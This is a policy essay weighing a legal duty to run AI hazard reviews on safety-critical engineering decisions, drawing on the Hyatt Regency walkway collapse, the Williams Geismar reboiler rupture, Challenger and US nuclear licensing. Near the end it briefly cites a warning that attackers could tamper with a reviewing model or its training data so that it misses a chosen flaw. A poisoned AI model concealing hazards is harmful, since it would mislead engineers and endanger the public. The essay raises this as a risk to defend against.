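# Requiring automated risk review of safety-critical engineering decisions: the arguments, accountability and enforcement

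## What an automated risk review is, and what a rule could require

An automated risk review is a structured search by software for hazards in a proposed engineering decision. The software is now usually an AI system built on a large language model, which reads drawings or process descriptions and lists what could go wrong. Some engineers already use such reviews by choice. A proposed rule would require an AI system to review a safety-critical engineering recommendation for risks before anyone accepts it. Few people have argued for exactly that rule, and most of the evidence on it comes from related cases, where engineers used AI voluntarily or a law required some other kind of check.

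How the rule would work in practice depends on whose work the AI reviews, who runs the AI, and what must happen after the review. A small decision from 1979 illustrates most of these points.

### The hanger rods at the Hyatt Regency

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded atrium of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, Missouri. The fullest technical account, the National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982), reports 113 dead and 186 injured. The Online Ethics Center's *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse* reports 114 dead and more than 200 injured.

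The fourth-floor walkway hung from the roof on steel rods, and the second-floor walkway hung directly below it. In the drawings the city approved, each rod ran unbroken from the roof, through a beam under the fourth-floor walkway, down to a beam under the second-floor walkway. A nut and washer beneath each beam held it up. Each rod carried both walkways, but each beam's connection to the rod carried only that beam's walkway.

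The steel fabricator, Havens Steel Company, replaced each long rod with two shorter ones in its shop drawings (the detailed drawings from which a fabricator cuts and drills the steel), dated January and February 1979. One rod ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beam, and the other ran from that beam, four inches further in, to the second-floor beam. PDHengineer's *Engineering Ethics* (2011), a training course and so not the strongest source, says the change was made because long rods were hard to get and would have had to be threaded along their whole length to fit the nut under the upper beam. The lower walkway now hung from the upper walkway's beams instead of the roof, so those beams' connections carried the weight of both walkways.

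The National Bureau of Standards worked out the figures for a single fourth-floor connection. A kip is 1,000 pounds of force, about 4.4 kilonewtons.

| | One long rod (approved) | Two rods (built) |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 20.3 kips | 40.7 kips |
| Least capacity expected under the building code | 33.9 kips | 68 kips |
| Average capacity, estimated from tests | 20.5 kips | 18.6 kips |

On the evening of the collapse, each fourth-floor connection carried at most about 21.4 kips. That was more than the connections could hold, but less than a third of what a connection designed to the code should have held.

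The table shows two faults. The change of rods doubled the load on the connection. The original connection also had only about 60 percent of the capacity the code required, although it would have held the people who were there that night. A reviewer who compared the new drawing with the old one would find the doubling and miss the earlier fault. The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all stamped the shop drawings as reviewed, whether or not they examined the change, and the engineers' part in this later became a licensing case. The investigators also wanted the original design calculations and any change orders for the walkways, but the mayor's office tried and failed to get them.

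A decision is safety-critical when an error in it can kill or injure people, almost regardless of the decision's size. The rod change looked like a matter of purchasing and threading, but each connection was holding up people with other people underneath, and the system had so little strength in reserve that the failure of any one connection would bring all of it down. A rule that applied only to "major" design changes would have missed this change. A rule based on what would fall if the part gave way would have caught it, but applying that rule takes a small risk analysis just to decide whether the full one is required. Changes also deserve particular suspicion because, as Leveson observes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, accidents usually follow some change in a system or its surroundings, and companies too often skip their own procedures for managing change.

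### How engineers search for hazards

Engineers had structured methods for identifying what could go wrong long before anyone considered using language models to do it. Three are very common, and AI tools mostly imitate them.

The process industries favour the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, and safety law already requires a study of this general kind at many chemical plants. A HAZOP team divides the plant diagram into segments and examines them one by one (Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur, 2024, *Evaluation of AI-assisted HAZOP Software Tools*). For each segment, the team pairs a quantity such as flow or level with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". If the segment is a tank with a level sensor and a controller that closes the inlet valve when the tank is full, "more level" means an overfull tank. The team then looks for causes, such as a stuck sensor, as well as consequences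 and existing safeguards, and recommends another safeguard if those seem inadequate.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. Each row of its table lists one part, one way it can fail, the effect and the likelihood. A row for the hanger rods might describe the nut at a fourth-floor connection pulling through the beam, which drops and shifts its load to the neighbouring connections, so that the walkway falls. Even that correct description would not have saved anyone if the analyst had rated the likelihood "remote" without adding up the loads.

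In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the analyst names the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them, draws a diagram of what controls what, and then tests every control action in it. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) sets out the four ways in which an action can be unsafe. With the command "close the valve", the controller could fail to send it when the tank is full, send it when closing is dangerous (perhaps because a pump would be pushing against the shut valve), send it too late, or withdraw it before the valve has fully closed. Finally, the analyst works out how each of these could happen, for instance through a wrong level reading.

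STPA exists because accidents can happen when nothing is broken. Leveson, who developed the theory behind it, uses the example of the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. An automatic protection system closed to keep liquid out of the flare, which trapped the gas building up in the reactor. Every safety device worked as intended until the vessel burst. She also describes a comparison at a fertiliser plant, where an experienced HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed a requirement on one valve that contributed to a later hydrogen fire. She is hardly neutral about HAZOP, and one plant is thin evidence. Still, the choice of method affects which hazards a review finds, and a rule that requires only "a structured risk review" leaves that choice open.

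Findings are then usually sorted with a risk matrix, a grid of severity against likelihood. A firm might score each from 1 to 5 and multiply them. Anyone would give the rod change 5 for severity. An engineer who assumes that the connection meets the code gives it 1 for likelihood, and a total of 5 probably leads to no action. An engineer who has calculated the load gives it 5 for likelihood, for a total of 25. The rating is therefore only as reliable as the load calculation. Under their functional safety standard, ISO 26262, carmakers instead rate severity, exposure (how often the dangerous situation arises) and controllability (whether someone can still avert the harm). Raeisdanaei and colleagues doubt that language models can reason well about such ratings, and think them better suited to the simpler question of what can go wrong.

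### What the software does

Automating this is attractive partly because there is so much to review. Raeisdanaei and colleagues point out that a small system with 20 control actions can yield 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios, which is a lot of careful work for a small team. In their method, engineers still write the losses and hazards and draw the control diagram. The model, in their case OpenAI's GPT-4o, receives all of this, including the diagram as an image, and drafts unsafe control actions and scenarios, 50 per prompt. An engineer then removes the ones that do not fit the system and adds others.

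Commercial tools have developed quickly. When Elhosary and colleagues surveyed 18 HAZOP programs in 2024, only two used AI. One of them took a written description of a plant segment and returned past incidents, questions for the team and a partly filled HAZOP table, but its users complained that it could not read diagrams. By June 2026 UpCodes (2026), a company that sells building-code software, was advertising a tool that reads structural and other drawings and lists issues by severity, each with its drawing page and code section. This is the vendor's own description, but it shows what such a tool takes in and produces. Contractors also use AI to compare one set of drawings with another. Thibault (2026) reports in *Trust but verify* that Novo Construction does this, and a review of the rod change would have had to start with such a comparison.

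To check the rods, a reviewing tool would need the approved drawings, the fabricator's drawings and the building code. A finding is any hazard or defect that the tool reports, and a good review would return two. The first is that the lower walkway now hangs from the upper one, which doubles the load on the fourth-floor connections. The second is that those connections fall short of the code with either arrangement of rods. The National Bureau of Standards could estimate the walkways' nominal weight from the contract drawings alone, so the weights would be available to the tool. Any given tool would need testing to show whether it does the calculation correctly.

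After that a person has to respond, most naturally the engineer of record, the licensed engineer who seals the design and is legally responsible for it. A recorded response is that engineer's written answer to a finding, accepting, correcting or overruling it, with reasons. The engineer can respond before the review is finished. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an AI system for STPA that is instructed to stop after each major part of the analysis, ask the engineer what to add, remove or expand, and invite challenges to its findings. Stopping early matters in a case like the rods, where everything that follows depends on having the load path right.

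### Whose work the AI reviews

In the simplest arrangement, an engineer proposes something and an AI system reviews it. For example, the fabricator redraws the rods, the structural engineer's office runs the tool on the new drawings, and the findings go to the person who was about to stamp the drawings. The STPA method above works this way, as do most products on sale.

The AI can also make the recommendation itself. For example, a purchasing department that can't obtain long rods might ask a design assistant what to do. If the assistant suggests two short ones, the rule would require it to review its own suggestion before anyone could accept it. This is quick and inexpensive, but it is a weaker check, because a model that misread the load path when drafting the detail may well misread it again. Developers can partly separate drafting from review. *HARNESS* (2025), which forecasts hazards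 at high-risk US Department of Energy sites, assigns retrieval, reasoning, validation and human feedback to separate software agents. But agents that run on the same underlying model could still share its blind spots.

A regulator could instead run the tool itself on the plans that applicants submit for permits. It would then choose the checks and could reject the plans. But it would see only the finished submission. The rod change came after the city had approved the design, so a permit review at the usual point would have examined the drawings from before the change.

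### How strong the rule is

Under the weakest rule, engineers *may use* an automated review, and a regulator will not hold it against them. Under a stronger one, someone *must run* the review. For the rods, that would have put a report in the project file, but nobody would have had to read it. Under a rule that every finding *must have a written answer*, the structural engineer would have had to accept the finding that the load had doubled or explain in writing why it did not matter, and that explanation would have been hard to write without doing the calculation. The strongest rule sets up a gate, a point that a decision cannot pass until it meets a stated condition. Here the design *must pass* the review, so Havens could not have cut steel until the tool had no open findings.

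If a rule requires projects to pass an automated review, someone needs the power to waive that requirement. The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* describes a 2025 trial of software that checks building-permit applications. In 4 of 29 applications, the software called for a land survey that city staff had waived. One of those projects was entirely inside an existing basement, so the steep slope outside was irrelevant. If a pass had been mandatory and nobody could waive it, that applicant would have had to pay for an unnecessary survey. A pass also covers only what the tool checks. Of the 90 reasons staff had logged for turning back the 29 applications, 35 concerned matters the pilot didn't check.

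Three arrangements and four strengths make twelve possible rules, but most of the debate concerns two. In both, an AI system reviews an engineer's proposal. One requires the engineer only to run the review, and the other also requires a written answer to it. Evidence from permits and other compulsory checks is more relevant to rules with a gate. Rules that require AI systems to review their own recommendations have had less discussion, and many of the arguments about the other arrangements do not apply to them, because there may be no engineer's judgement to check.

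### The nearest rule in force

The closest match in late 2026 appears to be a city permit rule. Since 1 September 2026, under a policy announced in *DPP to require CivCheck for eligible residential projects beginning Sept. 1* (2026), Honolulu's Department of Planning and Permitting has required applicants who want to build or alter a one- or two-family house to first put their plans through CivCheck, the product that Seattle tested. The department chose the tool and rejects applications that skip it. According to its guide, *Getting Started With CivCheck*, applicants upload their plans, answer questions and revise until the application meets every requirement. They can also leave comments for the city's reviewers, who then carry out the official review as before.

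CivCheck looks for missing documents and breaches of the code, so using it falls short of requiring generative AI to search an engineering decision for hazards. The City of Seattle explains that AI reads the plans and turns them into structured data, which fixed rules then check. A code check can be very valuable, and one that covered steel connections could have caught the problem with the Hyatt rods. It would have been much less likely to catch the danger at Moerdijk, which lay in how the parts worked together.

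Sequeira reports in *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* that Baltimore, Denver and Los Angeles have launched AI tools for housing permits. Officials in those cities talk of leaving final decisions to human reviewers. A new federal fund offers $200 million a year for local efforts to speed up permitting. Singapore has made its digital submission platform, CORENET X, compulsory for new projects of 5,000 square metres and above from 1 October 2026, according to the Building and Construction Authority in *New study shows cost and manpower savings from Design for Maintainability measures*. The authority's *Model Checker* page describes the platform's checker, which tests building models against selected rules, as a supplementary tool.

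Honolulu's rule also does not cover the buildings where an error like the one in Kansas City would do the most harm. The department planned to add commercial projects before the end of 2026, but in late November its guide still listed them as not yet available, so the software would not check the plans for a hotel atrium.

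## The case for requiring the review

No regulator or professional body appears to have made a full case for requiring engineers to run an AI risk review. Accident investigators, nuclear policy analysts and safety consultants have made parts of the case, usually in support of some other remedy. They offer five arguments, which do not all support the same rule.

### Hazard studies that missed the hazard

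The most direct evidence comes from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot fine or regulate anyone. Since the early 1990s, US rules have required plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals to carry out process hazard analyses, the best-known kind being the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). Kaszniak (2009), in *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses*, used CSB cases to argue that companies keep misapplying these methods, leaving hazards "undetected or unappreciated". Baybutt (2016), in *Process Safety Incidents*, reviewed 68 CSB investigations and found that the analysis was deficient in every case where the company had done one.

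That figure sounds worse than it is because the CSB investigates plants where something went wrong, so its cases leave out the studies that caught a hazard and prevented an accident. The cases can show how studies fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016) describes the most instructive case. At a Louisiana plant owned by the Williams company, two reboilers (heat exchangers in which hot water boils liquid propane) supplied heat to a distillation column. In the original design, open pipes joined both reboilers to the column, and a relief valve on top of the column protected all three vessels from excess pressure. In 2001 Williams fitted valves in those pipes so that workers could clean one reboiler while the other ran. Closing a reboiler's valves cut it off from the relief valve.

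On 13 June 2013 a supervisor investigating a drop in water flow apparently opened the hot water to the idle reboiler. Propane had leaked into it unnoticed during 16 months on standby. The heated liquid had no room to expand, and the vessel burst about three minutes later. Two employees died and 167 people reported injuries. By then Williams had reviewed the valves, or the equipment around them, five times.

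| When | Review | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2001 | Pre-startup safety review, a form with 21 questions | Reviewers left key questions blank, including one on pressure relief, and management approved the form |
| March–April 2001 | Change review, a checklist of "yes", "no" and "n/a" | Reviewers ticked that the valves need not be locked open and that the change needed no full hazard study |
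| 2001 | Process hazard analysis | The team considered the valves being wrongly closed, but foresaw only a minor upset |
| 2006 | Process hazard analysis | The team saw that the reboilers might lack pressure relief and recommended locking a valve open on each |
| 2011 | Process hazard analysis | The team relied on records that wrongly showed both locks in place |

A reviewing tool would have had a fair chance of finding the danger in 2001, because software is well suited to checking routine hazards exhaustively. The CSB calls overpressure a typical hazard for a pressure vessel, and quotes a design guideline that lists the case of a heat exchanger shut in on its cold side while the hot side still flows. A tool would also have had a fair chance of finding the danger before the 2018 explosion at Husky's refinery in Superior, Wisconsin. According to Insurance Journal's *'Ineffective' Safeguard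 Cited in Husky Oil Refinery Blast in Wisconsin* (2018), the company had considered a valve failing while open but not while closed.

An automated review would still have needed accurate drawings. The 2001 study team noticed that the plant's diagrams did not show the new valves, so a tool that read those diagrams would have assessed the old, safe arrangement. In 2006 the contractor leading the study wrongly believed that both reboilers ran at the same time. The CSB thinks this probably explains the team's unusual recommendation, which workers then carried out on only one reboiler. A language model given the same false premise could easily have produced the same advice.

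Such a review could catch the causes of other accidents only in part, or not at all. In 2024 a reactor exploded at Givaudan's caramel colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, killing two workers. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases Final Report on Fatal 2024 Explosion* (2026) explains that the company did not realise its sugar ingredient could decompose in a runaway reaction. The CSB recommended laboratory testing of the ingredients. If nobody has measured how a material reacts, a tool can at best flag the need for a test, though that would have been valuable here. A design review would not have found the cause of the 2023 explosion at Dow's plant in Plaquemine, Louisiana. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases Investigation Report on the 2023 Explosion* (2026) traces it to work lights that maintenance workers had left inside a drum.

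Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Reports to Insights*, classified 81 incidents from 2020 to 2025 by their main cause. The most common was equipment condition, with 22 incidents, followed by human and organisational factors, with 19. They attributed none mainly to a faulty hazard study. The CSB had not fully investigated these incidents, and its short summaries are unlikely to expose a flaw in a study done years earlier. Even so, the result should lower expectations of how many accidents better hazard studies alone would prevent.

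So the first argument works for some accidents, provided that software misses different things from people, and it supports a duty to run a review. Events at Geismar after 2006 support a further duty to follow up on findings, because by then people had found the hazard. Williams marked the recommendation "Complete" in January 2010, although no one had checked both reboilers. AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, lists poor follow-up and improper refusal of recommendations among ten common failings of hazard studies. Neither Kaszniak nor Baybutt calls for automation. Baybutt wants more competent practitioners and teams.

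### Small changes that get no study

An automated review could be cheap enough to run on every change. This argument has no prominent advocate, but it may be the most practical of the five. US rules require a full hazard analysis at least every five years, and changes made between those studies get a lighter review. At Williams, the people filling in the checklist decided that the valves did not need a full study. Running a tool on every change would remove the need to judge in advance which changes matter, which was also difficult with the hanger rods.

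A tool could also check more of the process than a busy reviewer does. The CSB criticised the Williams reviewers for concentrating on the new valves, their paperwork and their inspection schedule, and neglecting how the valves affected the rest of the process. Software that has the whole process diagram should be less likely to miss such effects.

However, engineers also need time to answer the tool's findings. Suppose a plant makes 500 changes a year and the tool returns ten findings on each. If each finding takes an engineer 15 minutes to answer, the answers take 1,250 hours a year, roughly two-thirds of one person's working time. If only the two most serious findings on each change need an answer, the total falls to 250 hours, or about six weeks. The low price of the software therefore justifies running it on every change, but not requiring an answer to every finding.

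A tool can also review only what someone submits. Manufacturing Dive (2026) reports that before the fatal 2025 explosion at U.S. Steel's coke works in Clairton, Pennsylvania, workers had used pressurised water on a type of valve for at least three years without a formal procedure. Nobody had proposed the practice as a change, so there was no document to review. The supervisor at Geismar was likewise dealing with an ordinary operating problem that morning, and Williams had neither a hazard analysis nor a written procedure for the work. This argument covers the small decisions that reach a drawing or a form, such as the rod change in Kansas City, but improvised work needs some other protection.

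### Documents that appear faster than people can check them

AI can now draft safety documents much faster than engineers can, but people still have to check them. The pressure this creates is clearest in the licensing of US nuclear reactors.

Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, criticizes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses civilian reactors, for guarding against the most remote risks while ignoring the harm caused by delay. The order gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and 12 months to decide whether an existing one may keep operating, and it requires staff reductions. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, a presentation by a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory, compares the 18 months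 with the roughly seven years and $500 million that the reactor developer NuScale spent on licensing.

The Department of Energy (2026) announced in March that an AI tool from Everstar had turned an existing safety analysis into a 208-page section of a licence application in one day, a job that would normally take a team four to six weeks. If an expert needs a week to check such a document, one expert can keep up with four to six teams of writers. A tool that finishes one document every working day would give that expert five weeks of checking each week.

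*The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the department's nuclear office intends to have AI draft licensing documents so that experts can concentrate on refining and reviewing them. The office also plans a "reviewing agent" to compare AI-written documents with NRC guidance. This automated review would be voluntary and aimed more at checking compliance than at finding new hazards.

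Meanwhile, the number of experienced human reviewers is falling. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* describes unusually high staff losses at the NRC and a White House budget proposal to cut nearly 200 more posts. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency's most senior people were leaving and that "interns and fellows" would replace them. The agency says it will still review every application independently.

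The NRC's outside oversight is shrinking too. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) covers a November rule that limits the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, to reviews that the agency considers legally necessary. The committee would also lose its power to recommend a new regulation and receive a response within 90 days. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. It would remove a duty to respond to expert advice while people are proposing a duty to respond to automated findings.

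Finan (2025) comes closest to making this argument explicitly. *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency*, a report for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, recommends that the NRC develop AI tools to review applications early and flag issues for staff and applicants to resolve. The tools would "supplement and accelerate human reviews". Finan's main aim is speed, and the report does not propose making the tools compulsory.

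Its figures also weaken the case for AI as the remedy. The NRC cut its schedule for reviewing TerraPower's Wyoming reactor from 27 months to 19, largely by running its own internal reviews in parallel. Dave found that 95 percent of the exchanges between applicants and the NRC, across more than 1,200 documents, involved no blocking issue, which suggests plenty of time can be saved without touching the difficult safety questions.

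The argument works only if the reviewing system catches mistakes that the drafting system makes. In the Everstar trial, the tool had trouble telling a safety limit from a normal operating range, and a reviewer built on the same model might have the same trouble. The argument therefore supports a duty to run a separate review on documents that AI has drafted. It gives less support to a duty to answer that review, since answering takes the time of experienced staff, whom the NRC is losing. An agency under a deadline could also use the automated review to justify having fewer of them. More reviewers or longer deadlines would relieve the same pressure, and nothing in the licensing case shows that software would do it better.

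### Warnings in writing

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in a joint of one booster rocket. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (about 12°C). Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that NASA did not accept that advice and asked for a reassessment. The data on temperature were "not totally conclusive", but they suggested that cold increased the risk, and the conditions were far outside past experience. Thiokol's managers conferred privately, then reversed the recommendation.

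The Presidential Commission found that the people who made the final decision did not know about the written advice or that Thiokol's engineers still objected. It concluded that they would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. That conclusion is the best support for the idea that managers under schedule pressure find it hard to ignore a written finding. Nobody prominent seems to have extended the idea to AI reviews.

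But Challenger is also an example of managers ignoring a written finding. Months before the accident, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, that the company stood "in jeopardy of losing a flight". The head of applied mechanics signed it in agreement. According to the Presidential Commission, NASA had been playing down the joint's problems in its management briefings.

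A written finding therefore has to reach the person who authorises the decision, and that person has to reply. If this rule had applied on the night before the launch, a named manager would have had to write down why it was acceptable to launch in conditions so far outside past experience, and the people with the final say would have had to read the reply. Managers might have launched anyway, but they would have known that the engineers objected.

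Software has one advantage over Thiokol's engineers, since nobody can wear it down in a late-night conference. But a manager can rerun it with slightly different wording until the finding disappears, so a rule would have to require keeping every run. A software finding also has no witness who can explain it to investigators, as Boisjoly could explain his warning. A manager may find an unsigned line in a list of 40 findings much easier to dismiss than an engineer's warning.

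Managers can overrule a written warning, but companies also go past gates. EHS Today's *CSB* reports that before the 2008 explosion at Bayer CropScience, production pressure led the company to start up a unit before it had finished the pre-startup safety review. Williams's managers approved a form with blanks in it. Seattle's permit trial showed that someone must also have the power to waive a gate that is wrong, and in many firms that person would be under the same schedule pressure. Baybutt proposes a designated technical authority who, as Primatech describes the role, is free of production pressure and can shut down a process without asking managers. Such an authority might have done more to prevent the Challenger disaster than any document. The argument supports giving someone senior a duty to answer written warnings, but it only weakly supports a gate.

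### Firms that would not volunteer

Companies that take hazards seriously may well buy good reviewing tools without a law, but others may not review hazards at all. In 2020 an explosion at Watson Grinding in Houston killed two workers and a nearby resident. The Big Red Guide reports that the US Chemical Safety Board found the firm had no effective programme for assessing the hazards of its propylene process. Voluntary guidance would probably have made little difference there.

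The CSB has made this kind of argument about ordinary hazard rules. After the Louisville explosion, it again asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Environmental Protection Agency to strengthen their rules on reactive chemicals. Primatech's *Causes of Process Safety Incidents* (2016) reports that only about 40 percent of the 68 incidents in Baybutt's analysis occurred in processes covered by OSHA's process safety rule. This figure does not show whether covered or uncovered processes are more dangerous, because that also depends on how many plants are in each group. The number of incidents in covered processes does show that compulsory hazard studies do not ensure that a firm is careful, and Williams is an example.

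The argument extends to AI only if a firm with little safety expertise could use the findings. Givaudan stored its 1978 reactor for years after another plant closed, then modified it and installed it in Louisville in 2021. A compulsory review at that point might have raised the question of whether the emergency relief system could cope if the sugar decomposed. The system would have needed to be about four times larger. Even a generic list of questions could be very useful to such a firm if it led someone to pay for a laboratory test.

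Of the five arguments, this one most strongly supports compulsion itself, but it mainly supports a duty to run the review. A firm without a competent engineer can meet a duty to answer the findings by writing "not applicable" beside each one. The rule would also need a broad scope, because one limited to OSHA's existing list of covered processes would miss most of the incidents that Baybutt counted. Without a rule, fear of lawsuits over not using the tool might persuade some firms, though probably those with the most to lose and the best lawyers. Lawmakers do sometimes make a tool compulsory for everyone, as some US states did when they required local governments to use permit software for home solar panels.

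### A second look and a written answer

These arguments best support a modest rule. Before anyone accepts a safety-critical change, the firm runs a reviewing tool on it, and engineers still carry out their usual reviews. The engineer responsible must record a response to each serious finding. The person who authorises the work sees the findings and the responses, but no finding stops the work by itself.

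At Geismar, the rule would have required Williams to run a tool on the proposed valves before installing them. A good tool would have reported that closing the valves cut a reboiler off from its relief valve, and that hot water could then make the reboiler burst. An engineer could have accepted the finding and added a relief valve to each reboiler, which the CSB considers a stronger safeguard than locking valves open. The engineer could also have overruled the finding by arguing that operators would never close the valves, but that written justification would have looked weak because Williams was buying the valves to close them.

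The rule is easier to defend than a gate because it relies less on the software. A false alarm requires a paragraph of explanation, whereas under a gate it could halt a project. If the software misses a hazard, the project is no worse off than it would be without the tool, provided engineers keep searching as carefully as before. Opponents have good reason to doubt that they would. The rule also requires more than filing a report, which would satisfy a duty merely to run the review but could go unheeded, as Boisjoly's memo did.

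The Geismar case suggests two additions to the requirement. First, an accepted finding should stay open until someone has inspected the finished work, because a finding wrongly marked "Complete" in a database misled the 2011 study team. Second, the review must be answered before the change is made. Williams began its change review on 2 March 2001, ten days after the shutdown in which it had installed the valves.

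## The case against requiring it

Even the modest rule has two groups of opponents. One wants to keep generative AI (software that produces text or images from patterns in its training data) out of safety approvals altogether. The other accepts that engineers may use it but does not think the law should require them to. Neither group seems to have written about this exact proposal, and some of their arguments fit it better than others.

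### Keeping generative AI out

The clearest demand for a ban comes from the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation that is mostly critical of the AI industry. Its *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the federal government to forbid generative AI in the permitting of nuclear plants. It argues that language models make too many mistakes, and that even tiny mistakes can defeat safety margins and expose the public to radiation.

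The argument behind the ban comes from *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), which Guerra and Khlaaf wrote for the AI Now Institute. Neither opposes nuclear power. In the institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, Guerra calls nuclear power safe, but only "because we make it safe", by spending a long time on licensing and on studying past failures.

A small error in a document can cause harm in later work that relies on it. Suppose a reactor's coolant normally runs at up to 500°C and must never exceed 550°C, but a drafting tool gives 550°C as the top of the normal range, one wrong number in several hundred pages. An engineer who later sets an alarm just above the normal range will then set it above the safety limit, and the operators will hear it too late. In the Department of Energy's trial, Everstar's tool had trouble distinguishing normal ranges from safety limits.

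Guerra and Khlaaf doubt that a human reviewer would reliably catch such an error, because the text around it would read well and look compliant. They expect automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, to make this worse. They think checking carefully enough to overcome it would probably take longer than writing the document without AI. They cite a study in which experienced programmers worked 19 percent slower with AI, but it tested tools from early 2025, and coding tools have improved greatly since then. They also compare models' scores of under 50 percent on a factual quiz with the 95 to 99 percent reliability expected of nuclear systems, but the quiz dates from 2024, and a quiz score and a plant's reliability measure different things. Their point about checking doesn't depend on either number, because if any figure in a document could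 be wrong, somebody has to check all of them.

Guerra and Khlaaf's other argument would hold even if the tool never made a mistake. They say that licensing documents exist because the people responsible for a reactor's risks should understand and control those risks. In Britain the main document is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. An operator comes to understand its plant by working out that argument, which involves comparing designs and finding weak points. If software writes the safety case, the operator gets the document without doing the work that builds this understanding. Guerra and Khlaaf mention a Microsoft demonstration in which the user asks a model to describe a diagram from a nuclear plant's renewal application, and they think anyone who needs to ask that should not be working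 on the licence.

Other specialists share the worry without wanting a ban. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, distinguishes struggle that produces understanding from struggle that merely gets in the way, such as managing a huge set of documents. Ideally, software would remove only the second kind, but he suggests that even editorial problems can lead to a sudden insight, so it may be hard to tell in advance which drudgery is safe to remove. Laura de Sousa Oliveira, a University of Wyoming chemist who leads a project in which AI will link computer models of heat in nuclear fuel, told Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) that she wouldn't want students to use AI while they are still learning how the calculations work.

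Two NASA researchers come closest to extending this argument from writing documents to checking them. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) reviewed 14 works on using language models in safety arguments, some of which had the model search for flaws, and concluded that nobody had yet shown the tools to be effective. The researchers point out that human error does not by itself make automation an improvement, because supervising a machine is a different task and researchers don't know how well people do it. Automation also can't remove the hard part, which is the thinking, but it can tempt people to skimp on it.

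How much this counts against automated risk review depends mostly on when the review happens. If engineers finish their own analysis before the tool reviews it, they have already done the work that builds understanding. The managers at Williams would, if anything, have understood their plant better after reading a finding about the reboiler valves. A ban would rule out this kind of second look as well as the drafting. Smith (2026) reports in *DOE Demonstrates AI Tool to Accelerate Nuclear Reactor Licensing* that the software in the Department of Energy's trial also identified gaps and missing information that would have to be addressed before a full licence application. It is hard to see whom forbidding that would protect. Guerra and Khlaaf could reply that engineers who expect a second look will take less care over the first, a claim researchers can test.

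Their security argument applies more directly to compulsory review. A reviewing tool needs the complete design, so requiring its use could oblige nuclear firms to hand sensitive data to an AI company. Guerra and Khlaaf also warn that an attacker could tamper with a model or its training data so that unsafe plants appear safe on paper. An attacker could similarly make a reviewing tool miss one particular flaw. Running the model on the firm's own computers would help to keep the data private, but it would not protect against a model that had already been tampered with.

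The US nuclear industry is currently moving away from anything like a ban. On a tour of TerraPower's reactor site in Wyoming in October 2026, the company's founder, Bill Gates, said, "We're using AI itself to check our plans, check our designs." A ban limited to permitting might not cover that work, much of which happens before a firm submits any application. The NRC is preparing a new AI strategy and hopes to reduce its inspectors' administrative work, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. An NRC official quoted in FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* said that experts always check the outputs, but Guerra and Khlaaf doubt whether people can do such checking well.

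Samantha Fowler, a Wyoming resident who researches nuclear projects in her own time, raised a different worry with Cowboy State Daily. She asked what would stop the use of AI from expanding once people rely on it for smaller things. The same worry applies to the modest rule, since a later legislature could treat the software as a reason to cut the human reviewers.

### Leaving the method to the firm

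The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates most workplace safety in Britain, including at chemical plants. The law it enforces rests mostly on the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974, which HSE says sets objectives "without prescribing how to achieve them". The firm or person with the legal duty chooses the method. HSE's reason is that whoever creates a risk is best placed to control it. Under a law like this, the Hyatt's designers would have had to make the walkways safe so far as was reasonably practicable, but they could have chosen whether to check the hanger rods by hand, ask a second engineer or run a reviewing tool.

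HSE does not appear to have taken a position on compulsory AI reviews, but they would fit awkwardly with its approach. It already expects firms to assess the risks of any AI use that affects health and safety, so a firm that relied on a reviewing tool would have to consider, for example, what would happen if the tool missed a hazard. A law requiring the tool would make firms introduce a risk that they would then have to manage.

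British firms are already experimenting with AI without being required to. HSE's study drew on about 250 cases of AI in development or use, and Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health* lists risk assessment and incident analysis among the uses. Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* that HSE staff contributed some of the examples. Cases collected this way show what firms are trying, but they can't show how many firms use AI or whether it has made any of them safer.

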